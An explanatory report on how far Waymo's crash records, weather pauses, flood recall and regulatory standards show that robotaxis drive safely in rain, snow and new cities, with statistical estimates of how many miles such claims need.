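An operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions in which a company declares a driving system fit to operate. A safety claim applies only within that domain. For example, a robotaxi company that stops its service in heavy rain can truthfully report a low crash rate, but that rate is not evidence that the system drives safely in heavy rain.

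Waymo's expansion to Denver illustrates the difference between driving in a snowy city and driving in snow. In July 2025, a Waymo representative said the company had not yet validated its system for driverless operation in snow (The Denver Gazette, 2025). In February 2026, Waymo (2026) said its sixth-generation system would allow it to expand to places with extreme winter weather, and it opened its Denver service that September. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* puts Denver's snowfall at about 56 inches a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service. But in late November, Waymo was still testing in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

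All three statements can be true if the taxis stay off the road on snowy days, so the opening of a service in Denver is not yet evidence of driverless operation in snow.

A company can respond to a failure by restricting the conditions in which its vehicles drive, as Waymo did after a flood. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which its vehicles might meet flooded, faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

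The car had detected the hazard and still responded wrongly, so a good warning score would not have been enough. A rule based on official warnings can also fail. CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reported that a storm in Atlanta in May left another empty Waymo taxi stranded in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. Waymo then suspended its service in Atlanta and, because of the forecast, in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

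In November, several Waymo taxis stalled during heavy rain in San Francisco. The company stopped its service for a day, then again the following week before more storms. A stalled taxi may block a street without injuring anyone, so crash statistics can omit such failures. A company that claims to handle all weather should also publish how many hours of service it cancelled, because passengers who need a taxi in a storm have no service during a pause. Pauses are not evidence of unsafe driving, and Waymo presents them as responsible operation.

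Limits on where a system drives can also narrow its domain. In the same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from freeways after incidents with emergency vehicles and construction sites, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in every state.

### What standards and rules ask for

Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, a company has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company has to define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed to operate in, and explain what the vehicle does when it leaves that domain. The standard sets no maximum forecasting error or minimum number of rainy miles, so an assessor has to judge whether the company's evidence covers the places and weather in the domain.

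ISO 34503 gives companies a common vocabulary for describing the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. Its main categories are scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as rainfall and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). By measuring rainfall, a company can replace "works in rain" with a claim about a specific rate in millimetres per hour, which others can test.

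Many countries outside the United States apply United Nations rules, which are more specific about what the vehicle must do. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a strategy for when weather shortens sensor range, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver. UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that leave the driver responsible. For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to describe the operational design domain. The vehicle must recognise when it reaches the limits of that domain and bring itself to a safe state.

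Waymo plans to start mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027. German law requires approval of both the vehicle type and the area in which driverless vehicles operate. A state authority approves the area, which gives it a chance to ask for local evidence, but the law doesn't require the company to show how a forecaster performs without local data.

### Crash rates by city

Waymo's best evidence is its crash record. Its safety data page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. The table gives the number of crashes with any reported injury per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

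| Area | Miles (million) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo argues that Atlanta has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, yet "the safety performance remained robust". Atlanta's rate corresponds to seven injury crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 1.67 per million miles. Even the upper end is about a quarter of the human rate, which supports Waymo's claim.

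The evidence on serious injuries in Atlanta is much weaker. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, which its page lists as a 100% reduction. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, one would expect 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and a system only as safe as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there.

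Atlanta also accounts for only 3% of the miles, so doubling its injury-crash rate would have raised the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.70. Like the pooled score in the Shifts benchmark, an overall average provides almost no information about the newest city.

### How the human rates are matched to place

Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in each area, excluding freeways. For injury crashes, it adjusts for underreporting, since an NHTSA study estimates that 32% are not reported to the police. It then gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most.

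A taxi fleet's crash rate should be compared with the human rate for the same mix of streets. As an invented example, suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 in the centre. If they drive 75% of their miles in the suburbs and the rest in the centre, their average is 3.5. For a fleet that drives 75% of its miles in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, the comparable human rate is 6.5. A fleet rate of 3.25 would be only 7% below the city average, but 50% below the human rate for the same mix of streets.

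The matching is reasonable, but it makes the percentages depend on estimates. Waymo's rate varies by a factor of 1.7 across the five areas, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4. San Francisco has the largest reduction mainly because its benchmark is high. The allowance for unreported crashes matters less, since without it the overall benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

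An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar overall result but a different order of cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own table, San Francisco has the largest reduction.

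The two comparisons count different crashes, and the institute's study covers fewer miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the institute found an 81% reduction in injury crashes alone, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall advantage therefore looks solid, but the advantage in a particular city depends on the measure used.

Weather pauses could bias the comparison in Waymo's favor if human crashes during storms stay in the benchmark. Suppose people drive 5% of their miles in storms and crash five times as often there. Their average crash rate would be 1.2 times their rate in good weather. Taxis that were as safe as people in good weather and stayed parked in storms would then appear 17% safer. That is well short of Waymo's 82%, so pauses cannot explain most of its advantage, but they do limit what the comparison shows about safety in bad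 weather.

The crash record does not isolate the forecaster's performance either, because a cautious planner or another driver can avoid a crash after a bad forecast. Waymo also maps a city and then drives there before carrying passengers, so the record supports its whole method of entering a city, including local preparation, but does not test zero-shot transfer.

### How many rainy miles would be enough?

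Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per mile in rain. The probability of no failures in n rainy miles is about

e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record without failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so

r = 3 / n

To show that its system's failure rate in rain is below one per million miles, a company needs 3 million rainy miles without a failure. If a tenth of its miles are rainy, it has to drive 30 million miles in all. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4.7 million rainy miles, or 47 million in all.

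Making a separate claim for each city multiplies the miles needed. Five cities would need 150 million miles in total if a tenth of the miles in each were rainy. If heavy rain made up 1% of the miles, a claim about it would need 300 million miles in a single city, more than Waymo has driven in all five areas combined. Waymo has driven a third of its miles in Phoenix, a desert city that probably accounts for few of its rainy miles.

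The evidence for snow is further behind. *Creating an all-weather Driver* mentions tens of thousands of miles in snow. If this meant 50,000 miles without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 60 per million miles, 16 times the human benchmark for injury crashes. In *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, a company representative says snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data. At 5%, collecting 3 million snowy miles would take 60 million miles of driving.

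Wayve's tour of 10,000 hours would cover 200,000 miles at an assumed average of 20 mph. Even with no injury crashes over that distance, the same formula would give an upper bound of 15 injury crashes per million miles. The supervisors may also have prevented crashes that the system would have caused.

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that nobody changes the system, but the rate can differ between drizzle and a downpour, and companies update their software regularly. A company may argue that earlier miles still count after a small update, but it should explain why the change could not have made the system drive worse in rain.

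Waymo supplements road miles with tests on closed courses, where it can make a vehicle lose grip on ice, and in simulation, where it has recreated a rare snowfall in New Orleans. These methods can cover dangerous situations that a fleet might meet only once in several years. However, engineers have to choose the situations and model how people react to them, and a system can do well in simulation only because the simulated drivers behave unrealistically.

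Forecasting evidence accumulates much faster than crash evidence. Driving 1,000 miles in rain at 20 mph takes 50 hours. A vehicle that forecasts the motion of five nearby road users every 10 seconds would make 90,000 forecasts in that time, and it can check each one within seconds. Many of these forecasts come from the same streets and showers, so they provide less evidence than 90,000 independent cases would. Still, a company could report forecasting error in rain long before it had enough miles for a useful crash rate.

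### Why public benchmarks cannot settle these claims

Even if a forecaster trained in Boston loses half its accuracy in Pittsburgh, this does not prove that Waymo's system would too. Waymo's scaling study used nearly 800 times as many hours of driving as its public motion dataset contains. Its vehicles also combine cameras, lidar and radar with the company's own maps, and a remote worker can advise a vehicle that is stuck. Any of these could reduce the loss of accuracy or its consequences. Wayve uses no HD maps, so tests of map-based forecasters are even weaker evidence about how its system would perform.

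A good benchmark result is equally weak evidence about a deployed system. Most benchmarks have cleaner tracks than a car gets on the road, include little bad weather, and often test on streets that overlap with the training streets. A low forecasting error also doesn't show that the planner will respond correctly. For example, the taxi that drove into the water had already detected it.

Benchmarks are more useful for deciding what to ask a company. The nuPlan results, for example, are a reason to ask for errors broken down by city, and the tests with bent roads are a reason to ask how often predicted paths leave the road in a new city.

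### What a sound report would state

A sound report would begin with the software version, the operational design domain and the hours of service that the company cancelled. For each new city, it would list the maps, recordings and training that preceded the test, and state whether they covered the test streets. It would define rain and snow by measured intensity and give the number of miles, motion forecasts and failures in each category, including road users that the sensors missed.

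The table shows invented results in two new cities for a forecaster trained elsewhere and for local forecasters trained on a similar amount of data. Errors are minFDE in metres, and the last column gives the share of true positions that fell inside the 90% regions of the forecaster trained elsewhere.

| Conditions | Forecasts | Imported forecaster | Local forecaster | Inside 90% regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
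| City A, dry | 50,000 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 89% |
| City A, rain | 5,000 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 87% |
| City B, dry | 20,000 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 88% |
| City B, rain | 1,000 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 71% |
| All forecasts | 76,000 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 88% |

Over all forecasts, the imported forecaster's error is only 9% above the local one's, and its regions are almost as reliable as intended. In City B's rain, its error is 75% higher, and its regions miss the true position 29% of the time instead of 10%. A company that published only the overall results in the bottom row would hide the rain results, which should delay its service in wet weather.

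The local forecaster is the same model trained locally, and it does much better in City B's rain, so rain there is not simply hard to predict. The report should also give the worst results within each row, such as the error that only 1% of forecasts exceed.

For each row of the results table, the report should state what share of large errors the system's uncertainty estimates flagged at a fixed false-alarm rate, and how many seconds of warning they gave before the error mattered. Without these times, a warning just before a crash, as in the cases NHTSA reviewed, would count as a detection even though the driver or planner would have no chance to act.
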